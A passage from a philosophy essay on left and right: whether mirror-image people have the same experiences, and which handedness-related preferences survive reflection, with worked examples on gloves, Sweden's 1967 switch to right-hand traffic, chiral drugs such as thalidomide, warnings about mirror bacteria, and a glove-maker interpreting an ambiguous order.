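He then points out that Lee's argument assumes Simon's experiences are reliable. The equation implies that both signs give Simon the same experience, but it doesn't specify what that experience is like. Perhaps he sees MIT whichever sign is in front of him. His experience would then be as definite as Ada's, but he couldn't use it to tell which sign was there. There may be no good answer to why he should see MIT rather than TIM, but it is equally hard to say why a given brain state should go with seeing red rather than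 green.

Lee's argument also depends on Simon's whole body being symmetrical, not just his brain. Baker describes a "Triangle Man" with a symmetrical brain and lopsided triangular eyes. The eyes send his brain a positive charge when he sees MIT and a negative charge when he sees TIM. He could reliably experience MIT and TIM differently, even though neither charge is handed.

Lee's remaining conclusion is that anyone who reliably perceives left and right must have a bodily asymmetry that affects their brain. Ordinary people easily meet this condition, and the agent in the corridor had to meet it too to tell one end from the other. Ada can trust the look of left only because her body already has such an asymmetry. Twin's body has the mirror image of it, so the same look leads her to the opposite side.

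### A paradox about looking left

If the flash looks the same to Ada and Twin, what is that look telling them? Cutter finds a contradiction between four claims that each seem true:

1. Twin's experience of her flash is just like Ada's.
2. Either both women see correctly or neither does.
3. Ada sees correctly.
4. Anyone who has an experience just like Ada's sees correctly only if there is a flash on their left.

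The second and third claims imply that Twin sees correctly. Together with the first and fourth, this implies that there is a flash on her left. But the flash is on her right, as Ada and the rest of us use the word "right".

Cutter thinks the second claim is very hard to deny. If the universe had a mirror-image half trillions of light years away, and Twin lived there, then for a relationalist she and Ada would differ only in which individual each of them is. It would be bizarre if only one of them saw correctly. The same scenario supports the first claim, provided that two people alike in every physical respect, including their relations to everything else, have the same experiences. Even someone who thinks that experience is not physical can accept this, if laws connect physical states with experiences. Mirroring Ada doesn't seem to break any such law.

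This leaves the third and fourth claims. To reject the third, Cutter borrows an idea that Chalmers developed for colour. On this view, Ada's experience is an illusion in one respect, because it presents the flash as having a primitive kind of leftness that nothing has. But it also accurately represents the ordinary relation that normally causes such experiences. Cutter tentatively prefers this answer, although it means that we never see even the positions of things quite as they are.

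One could reject the fourth claim by saying that what an experience is like doesn't determine what it represents, or that the look presents only the flash's tendency to produce that look in the viewer, which both flashes have. Cutter also considers whether the experience might relate the flash to an asymmetrical part of the viewer's body. If Ada wears a wedding ring on her left hand, the flash may look closer to the hand with the ring. But she would still see a difference between left and right if she took off the ring and stood as symmetrically as she could. Her heart and brain would remain asymmetrical, but she isn't aware of them when she looks at a screen.

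All the answers that Cutter considers workable separate the look of left from the physical side that we call left.

### Is there a look of left at all?

Chalmers goes further and tentatively suggests that the experiences of left and right don't differ in kind, but only through memories, habits and other associations. Ada reads from left to right and holds her scissors in her right hand, so a reversed page or pair of scissors would look odd to her. If we reversed all her associations as well, he thinks her life would feel the same to her.

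He argues for this by imagining Simon in a symmetrical universe, where a chance event produces a flash on one side of him. For a relationalist, the event has only one possible physical outcome, just as there was only one when Huggett added a symmetrical body to the lone hand's universe. If a leftish look and a rightish look differed in kind, Simon could have either experience with that same physical outcome, so experience would depend on something beyond the physical facts. Chalmers doubts that we differ from Simon here, because over time Simon could develop an asymmetrical brain very like ours.

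The argument assumes that reversing the physical situation would reverse the experience. In Baker's example of the unreliable Simon, it wouldn't, because Simon sees MIT either way. So one can accept relationalism and still believe that left has its own look, but only by also accepting an unexplained link between brain states and looks.

Cutter rejects Chalmers's view mainly because, when he attends to his own experience, the difference between how left and right look seems as obvious to him as the difference between red and green. He reports that most of the philosophers of mind he has asked agree with him. Chalmers thinks this impression is much weaker than it is for colour. Cutter also imagines that Ada believes a flash was on her left when it was on her right. On Chalmers's view, her belief would be false but her experience could still be accurate, which seems wrong if she formed the belief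 simply by looking.

### Universes with and without mirror symmetry

The weak force complicates all these cases, because an exact mirror image of Ada's world would not obey our laws of physics. *Does it feel any different to be reverse-chiral life?*, a 2026 essay on the philosophy blog Unstable Ontology, avoids the problem by imagining a universe much like ours whose laws have perfect mirror symmetry. Some philosophers in that universe still insist that clocks have a hidden handedness, and others that a soul determines which way round a clock looks.

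The essay concludes that mirrored people would probably feel no different. When Ada looks at a normal clock and then at a backwards one, her brain produces two different patterns of activity, which are not just mirror images of each other. When Twin looks at a clock on her own planet, her brain activity is the mirror image of Ada's in front of a normal clock. In a universe with mirror symmetry, Twin's activity and Ada's are physically the same. If experiences go with patterns of brain activity, Twin's clock looks normal to her just as Ada's looks normal to Ada. The essay extends this conclusion to universes where objects have a hidden handedness, because nobody could detect it.

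In our universe, Twin could only be an approximate mirror image of Ada. We could in principle build her from ordinary atoms in a mirrored arrangement. A reflection leaves electric charges unchanged, so it wouldn't turn her atoms into antimatter and make her vanish in a flash, as Lee worried. Twin's chemistry would differ from an exact mirror image of Ada's only through the weak force, whose effect on molecules is so small that nobody has yet detected it. Cutter argues that an approximate mirror image is enough, so long as experience doesn't depend on trivial microscopic differences, and it would be remarkable if it depended on one this small.

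### Where should Twin's lamp go?

Suppose Ada likes the look of a lamp on her left. She cares only about how the lamp looks to her, not where it really is. The views disagree about where to put Twin's lamp to give her the same experience.

| View | Where Twin's lamp should go |
|---|---|
| Reflecting everything leaves experience the same (Baker, Cutter and the essay) | On the side that Twin calls left and we call right |
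| Intrinsic handedness shapes experience (the absolutist view that Lee leaves open) | On the side that we call left |
| Left has no look beyond its associations (Chalmers) | On the side that Twin calls left, because it has the same associations for her |
| Nobody can compare the experiences of different people | There is no answer |

Lee considers the last view a last resort, though Chalmers takes it seriously as an alternative to his own.

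Twin would be pleased with the result on the first and third views. On the absolutist view she would complain, because the experience she has always enjoyed is the one Ada has when a lamp is on the right. On this view, the two women describe their preference in the same words but want opposite experiences.

Ada might also want the lamp to *be* the way it looks. If Cutter's preferred answer to the paradox is correct, no lamp can satisfy her, because nothing has the primitive leftness that her experience presents. If her experience presents only a tendency to look that way, any lamp that looks the way she wants will satisfy her, and the same goes for Twin.

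Simon could use the same words as Ada, but his preference would give us no reason to put a lamp on one side of him rather than the other. As long as he and the rest of his room are symmetrical, he has the same experience either way.

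## Which preferences about handedness survive reflection?

Ada's wish about her lamp concerned how left looks, but most people who care about left and right want something else. A customer wants a glove that fits, a driver wants to keep to the same side as everyone else, and a patient needs the form of a medicine that works. We can write each preference as a short formula and calculate what a reflection does to it.

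### Preferences as products of signs

Give every handed thing a sign, +1 for one kind and −1 for the other. For gloves we can keep g = +1 for a right glove and g = −1 for a left one. Let m be the sign of the hand that needs a glove. The glove fits if the two signs are the same, so the customer wants

gm = +1.

Reflecting only the glove changes gm to −1, and the glove no longer fits. Reflecting both the glove and the hand multiplies gm by (−1)(−1) = +1, which leaves it unchanged. The product would also be the same if we had called left positive and right negative.

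We can write any utility function for one glove and one hand as

U = k₀ + k₁g + k₂m + k₃gm,

because four constants are enough to fit its values in the four possible states. Reflecting both things reverses k₁g and k₂m and nothing else. The preference therefore survives only if k₁ and k₂ are zero, which leaves a preference about whether the glove and the hand match. "A left glove that fits the hand", for example, is

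U = ¼(1 + gm) − ¼(g + m).

The first bracket is the mirror-even part of the goal and the second is the mirror-odd part. If there are more than two handed things, the products of an even number of their signs survive reflection.

Laws can have signs too. Imagine a hand whose fingers curl in the direction that decaying cobalt nuclei spin, and whose thumb points the way most of the emitted electrons go. Let w be the sign of that hand. In our world it is a left hand, so w = −1. The value of w stays the same if we reflect only the contents of the world, but changes sign if we reflect the laws too.

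In the table, d is the side of the road a driver uses, e is the side the other drivers use, x is the sign of a medicine's molecules, b is the sign of the patient's biochemistry, and s is the sign of a spiral.

| Preference | What it favours | Reflect only the object | Reflect all contents | Reflect contents and laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glove that fits my hand | gm = +1 | Reversed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
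| Driving on the side that others use | de = +1 | Reversed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The form of a medicine that my body can use | xb = +1 | Reversed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A glove of the hand that cobalt picks out | gw = +1 | Reversed | Reversed | Unchanged |
| Left-handed spirals, for no further reason | s = −1 | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |

The last row assumes that each spiral is left or right by itself, which a relationalist denies.

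### Why Sweden changed sides

"Left" can name a place as well as a kind of object. Huggett's example is Homer Simpson, whose hands have so little detail that neither is handed, though we can still tell which one is his left. A side of the road works similarly. Three arrows give it a sign: one pointing forward, one up, and one from the driver towards the oncoming traffic. We set the sign to +1 for driving on the right.

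At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, reports that the country had about 2 million motor vehicles. If n of N drivers have changed sides, n(N − n) pairs of drivers disagree. This number is zero at the beginning and the end, and largest halfway through, when it would have reached a trillion with one driver per vehicle. The authorities therefore stopped traffic for five hours in most of the country, and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm, so that everyone could change at once.

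If Swedes had only wanted to match one another, they would have had no reason to stop driving on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83% voted to stay on the left. But two other products were −1. All of Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and accidents involving Swedish cars abroad or foreign cars in Sweden were increasing faster than cross-border traffic. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic because it puts the driver near the middle of the road, with a better view for overtaking. Parliament voted for the change in 1963 by almost 6 to 1. Switching to the right made both products +1.

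However, many other things had been designed for driving on the left. The change cost over 600 million kronor (about $120 million). Slightly more than half went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles, and about 40% on streets and traffic controls. Before 1963, every Swedish bus had its doors on the left, where passengers would have stepped into traffic after the change. Operators rebuilt some buses and replaced others, and 1,500 of the new ones had doors on both sides so they could run in either kind of traffic. Car owners had to replace headlamps that shone further to one side.

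If someone could have reflected all of Sweden overnight, including its buses, signs and habits, nobody would have had to convert anything. Swedes would then have driven on the same side of the road as their neighbours, but their steering wheels would still have been on the wrong side for their roads.

Sweden had 1,077 road deaths in 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965, according to Popular Science. The fall alone doesn't prove that driving on the right was safer, since the government had also lowered speed limits and drivers were probably being careful. To separate these effects, Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, found a combination of other European countries whose accident figures matched Sweden's after 1967, when they all drove on the right with the wheel on the left. He then compared Sweden with that combination before 1967. He estimated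 that right-hand traffic reduced the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%, and that an earlier change would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. These estimates assume that the combination also shows what would have happened in Sweden before 1967 if Swedes had already driven on the right.

Driving on the right is no better in itself than driving on the left. In 2009, Samoa switched from the right to the left to match the countries around it.

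Pedestrians' habits changed more slowly than the traffic did. In a study before the change, 70% of pedestrians looked to the right before stepping off the kerb and 15% looked to the left. In left-hand traffic, "look right" and "look towards the nearest cars" are the same advice. After the change they were opposites, and Baldwin cites a report that about twice as many pedestrians as before were looking the wrong way first. They were looking in order to avoid the cars, so they should have kept looking towards the nearest ones.

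### Medicines with two forms

Levodopa treats Parkinson's disease because the body converts it into dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. *Chirality of New Drug Approvals (2013–2022)* (McVicker and O'Boyle, 2024) explains that the body can't do this with levodopa's mirror image. In 1967 doctors tried an equal mixture of the two forms, which relieved the symptoms but had serious side effects, including a shortage of certain white blood cells. Levodopa alone worked better and was less toxic.

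The benefit depends on xb, because the enzymes that process levodopa are handed too. A patient whose whole body was reflected would need the mirror form. (This ignores the weak force's tiny effect on molecules.)

Sometimes the best treatment is an equal mixture of a drug's two mirror-image forms. Both forms of the painkiller tramadol relieve pain, though in different ways. One is stronger but causes more nausea and vomiting, and patients did best overall on the equal mixture. That mixture is its own mirror image, so a doctor could order it by radio without knowing what the listener meant by "left".

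Thalidomide shows why the time at which we measure a sign matters. Doctors prescribed this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects. In *Understanding the Thalidomide Chirality in Biological Processes by the Self-disproportionation of Enantiomers* (2018), Tokunaga, Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the harm to one of its two mirror-image forms, S, which binds the protein involved about ten times as strongly as the other form, R. Selling only R would not have prevented the disaster, because the two forms turn into each other in the body. McVicker and O'Boyle therefore conclude that either one could cause birth defects.

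The half-life of this process in blood serum is about an hour. If that is the time it takes for the surplus of one form over the other to halve, then t hours after starting with pure R, the surplus is 2⁻ᵗ of the total. After one hour it is ½, so the mixture is 75% R and 25% S. After three hours it is ⅛, or about 56% R and 44% S. A pregnant patient who chose pure R would therefore still have had S in her blood soon after taking it.

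This makes it puzzling that R seemed harmless in animal experiments published in 1979. Tokunaga and colleagues suggest that when some R turns into S, the two forms pair up and drop out of solution, leaving mostly R dissolved. Each pure form is about 5.5 times as soluble in water as an equal mixture of the two. When they stirred three parts of R and two of S in water for an hour, the dissolved part was about 98.5% R. Something similar might have happened in the animals, which had received very large doses. But Tokunaga and colleagues did their experiments in glassware, and the results give no reason to think R is safe in pregnancy.

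### Bacteria of the opposite hand

Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In the National Academies' *Chirality and Its Possible Origins* (2026), the astrobiologist Lynn Rothschild compares the way biological molecules fit together to a glove that fits only one hand. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a cell with all of these molecules reversed.

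A mirror bacterium living alone with mirror-image food should behave like an ordinary one, because its parts would still match one another. Differences would appear when it met ordinary life. If β is the sign of its biochemistry and b is the sign of another organism's, βb would be −1 for every animal and plant on Earth.

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror-image organisms, and published a 299-page technical report with their evidence. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes their reasoning. Enzymes and parts of the immune system recognise molecules by shape, and often fail to recognise mirror images. Mirror molecules could therefore make long-lasting drugs, but a mirror bacterium might evade the body's defences and cause severe infections. The bacterium would also be at a disadvantage, because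 the same mismatch would let it use fewer of the nutrients around it.

The group estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away. WHO (2026) notes that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. According to the United Nations University, the UN's scientific advisers consider the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a 2025 conference statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

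Some scientists think the danger is less clear. AAI (2025), a news report from the American Association of Immunologists, describes one critic's complaint that the warning said too little about how the immune system and existing drugs might respond. At the National Academies workshop, one speaker said that ordinary bacteria already have some right-handed amino acids in their cell walls. Another thought that some single-celled predator could probably at least start to eat a mirror bacterium, and a third said that the immune system seems able to detect many mirror molecules. Their examples suggest that part of the body's response may not depend on βb. The formula identifies what could change, but we would need experiments to measure how much.

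The wish to avoid mirror bacteria survives a reflection of everything in the world. People on a fully mirrored Earth would have the same reason to fear the bacteria that live harmlessly on us as we have to fear mirror bacteria.

### Wanting left-handed spirals for no further reason

Singapore's Helix Bridge is shaped like a DNA molecule, but its designers made it left-handed, whereas ordinary DNA is right-handed. Suppose a collector wants the world to contain more left-handed spirals like the bridge. If she likes them because they differ from DNA, her preference is about the product of two signs, the spiral's handedness and DNA's, and behaves like the wish for a glove that fits. If she simply wants them to be left-handed, for no further reason, her preference is what philosophers call brute. She could act on it by breeding snails, for instance, since a single gene reverses the coil of some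 species' shells (Nautilus, 2025).

A relationalist can make sense of this preference within our world. The way people use "left" already sorts spirals into two classes, so any new spiral is either one that she wants or one that she doesn't. But suppose she compares whole worlds that contain only ten spirals, seven of one handedness and three of the other. She would like the seven to be left-handed. For a relationalist, though, "seven left and three right" and "three left and seven right" describe the same world, so she cannot prefer one to the other. Dasgupta's labelled worlds would let her write down a ranking, but the two entries would differ only in their labels.

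She could still care about how unequal the numbers are. If the spirals have signs s₁ to s₁₀, then

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀)² = (7 − 3)² = 16,

whichever kind we call positive. Multiplying out the square gives only products of two signs, so a preference for a high or low value survives reflection. But this is a preference for uniformity or variety, and the collector wanted left-handed spirals.

An absolutist who thinks each spiral is left- or right-handed in itself can make sense of the collector's preference. On this view, there are two mirror-image worlds with ten spirals, and she prefers the one with seven left-handed spirals. But if the laws have mirror symmetry, she could never discover that she lived in the other world. Her mirror image there would, like Twin, call the seven right-handed spirals "left" and be just as pleased, although the absolutist would say that world is worse by the collector's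 original preference.

The dispute also affects whether left-handed and right-handed spirals could differ in intrinsic value, the value a thing has solely because of what it is like in itself. If two mirror-image spirals differ only in how they match other things, they are alike in themselves and must have the same intrinsic value. The same is true if being left-handed consists in matching an orientation of space, because that is a relation to something outside the spiral. If handedness is an intrinsic shape, as Parsons holds, the spirals could differ in intrinsic value.

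The collector could reply that she never claimed intrinsic value. People often value things for their own sake because of their relation to something else, as they might value a letter from a grandparent. She might value left-handed spirals in the same way, because they belong to the class we call "left". That seems consistent, but her preference then depends on hands, bridges and other things in our world, and we have to ask which of them she means.

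### When the hand and the cobalt disagree

The glove-maker faces that question if its only instruction is "make left gloves". Suppose it has a wooden left hand on its bench. "Left" could mean "the same handedness as this hand", which makes the goal gm = +1, or "the handedness that the weak force picks out", which makes the goal gw = +1. In our world m = w = −1, so the same gloves satisfy both goals.

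Suppose all the contents of the world were reflected overnight but the laws stayed the same. The wooden hand would change to m = +1, but w would still be −1. The glove-maker should then make right gloves if the goal referred to the hand, and left gloves if it referred to the weak force.

The glove-maker could discover that something had changed. Its memory and records would be reflected too, so the workshop would look normal. According to those records, most of the cobalt electrons in Wu's experiment leave in the direction of the thumb of the wooden hand on the bench. If the glove-maker repeated the experiment, most of them would leave the opposite way. The product mw has changed from +1 to −1, whatever axes are chosen. The experiment can't determine whether the glove-maker was supposed to follow the wooden hand or the electrons.

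We would see the same result if the law had reversed and all the contents had stayed the same. An absolutist can distinguish the two cases, and the answer differs between them if the goal was about leftness itself.

| What changed overnight | "Like the wooden hand" | "As the weak force picks out" | "Left in itself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contents | Make right gloves | Make left gloves | Make left gloves |
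| Only the law | Make left gloves | Make right gloves | Make left gloves |

A goal about leftness itself therefore coincides with the goal of matching whichever anchor did not change, but the glove-maker can't find out which one that was. For a relationalist who can't compare today's gloves with yesterday's, the two rows describe one situation. The glove-maker can then choose only between matching the hand and matching the cobalt.

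### Did the goal ever mean one or the other?

Watching what people ordered in the past would not help. Suppose the glove-maker gives probability p to the hand and 1 − p to the weak force. The expected value of a glove, on a scale from −1 to +1, is

g[pm + (1 − p)w].

While w = m, this equals gm for every value of p, so any record of orders, sales and complaints fits both meanings equally well. Once w = −m, it becomes (2p − 1)gm, which depends on p, and p could not have been learned from that record.

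One could reply that there was nothing to reveal. The customer who asked for a left glove had never imagined a world in which hands and cobalt would call for different gloves, so perhaps nothing in the preference settled what to do there. If so, p doesn't measure the glove-maker's ignorance, because there is no fact to know. A glove-maker that picked the hand would be adding to the customer's preference, even if it believed it was only interpreting that preference.

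This reply seems too strong for most orders. People had names for hands and gloves long before 1957, and nobody buying gloves then was thinking of radioactive decay. The weak force has no part in making a glove fit a hand, whereas gold's atomic number explains why gold behaves as it does. That makes "left" a poor comparison with "gold", a word that arguably referred to a particular element before anyone knew about atomic numbers. If the customer wants to wear the glove, the glove-maker should follow the hand, just as Swedish pedestrians should have followed the cars.

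The glove's purpose can even matter more than the word the customer uses. Huggett imagines people from a mirror-image universe arriving on Earth, and says we could recognise them because they would misidentify their left hands. If one of them had a cold right hand and asked for a "left" glove, a glove-maker who followed our use of the word would sell her one that didn't fit, so she would do better to show the glove-maker her hand.

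The reply is much more convincing for the collector, who has no purpose that would give her a reason to choose between the bridge and the cobalt. We could describe the reflected world to her and ask which spirals she would want in it, but her answer might depend on how we described it. Once she had been reflected herself, she might also point to the spirals that match her own hands and say she had always meant those. If she had no view before we asked, her answer would be a new preference. The glove-maker's customers might likewise have to decide something they had never decided.
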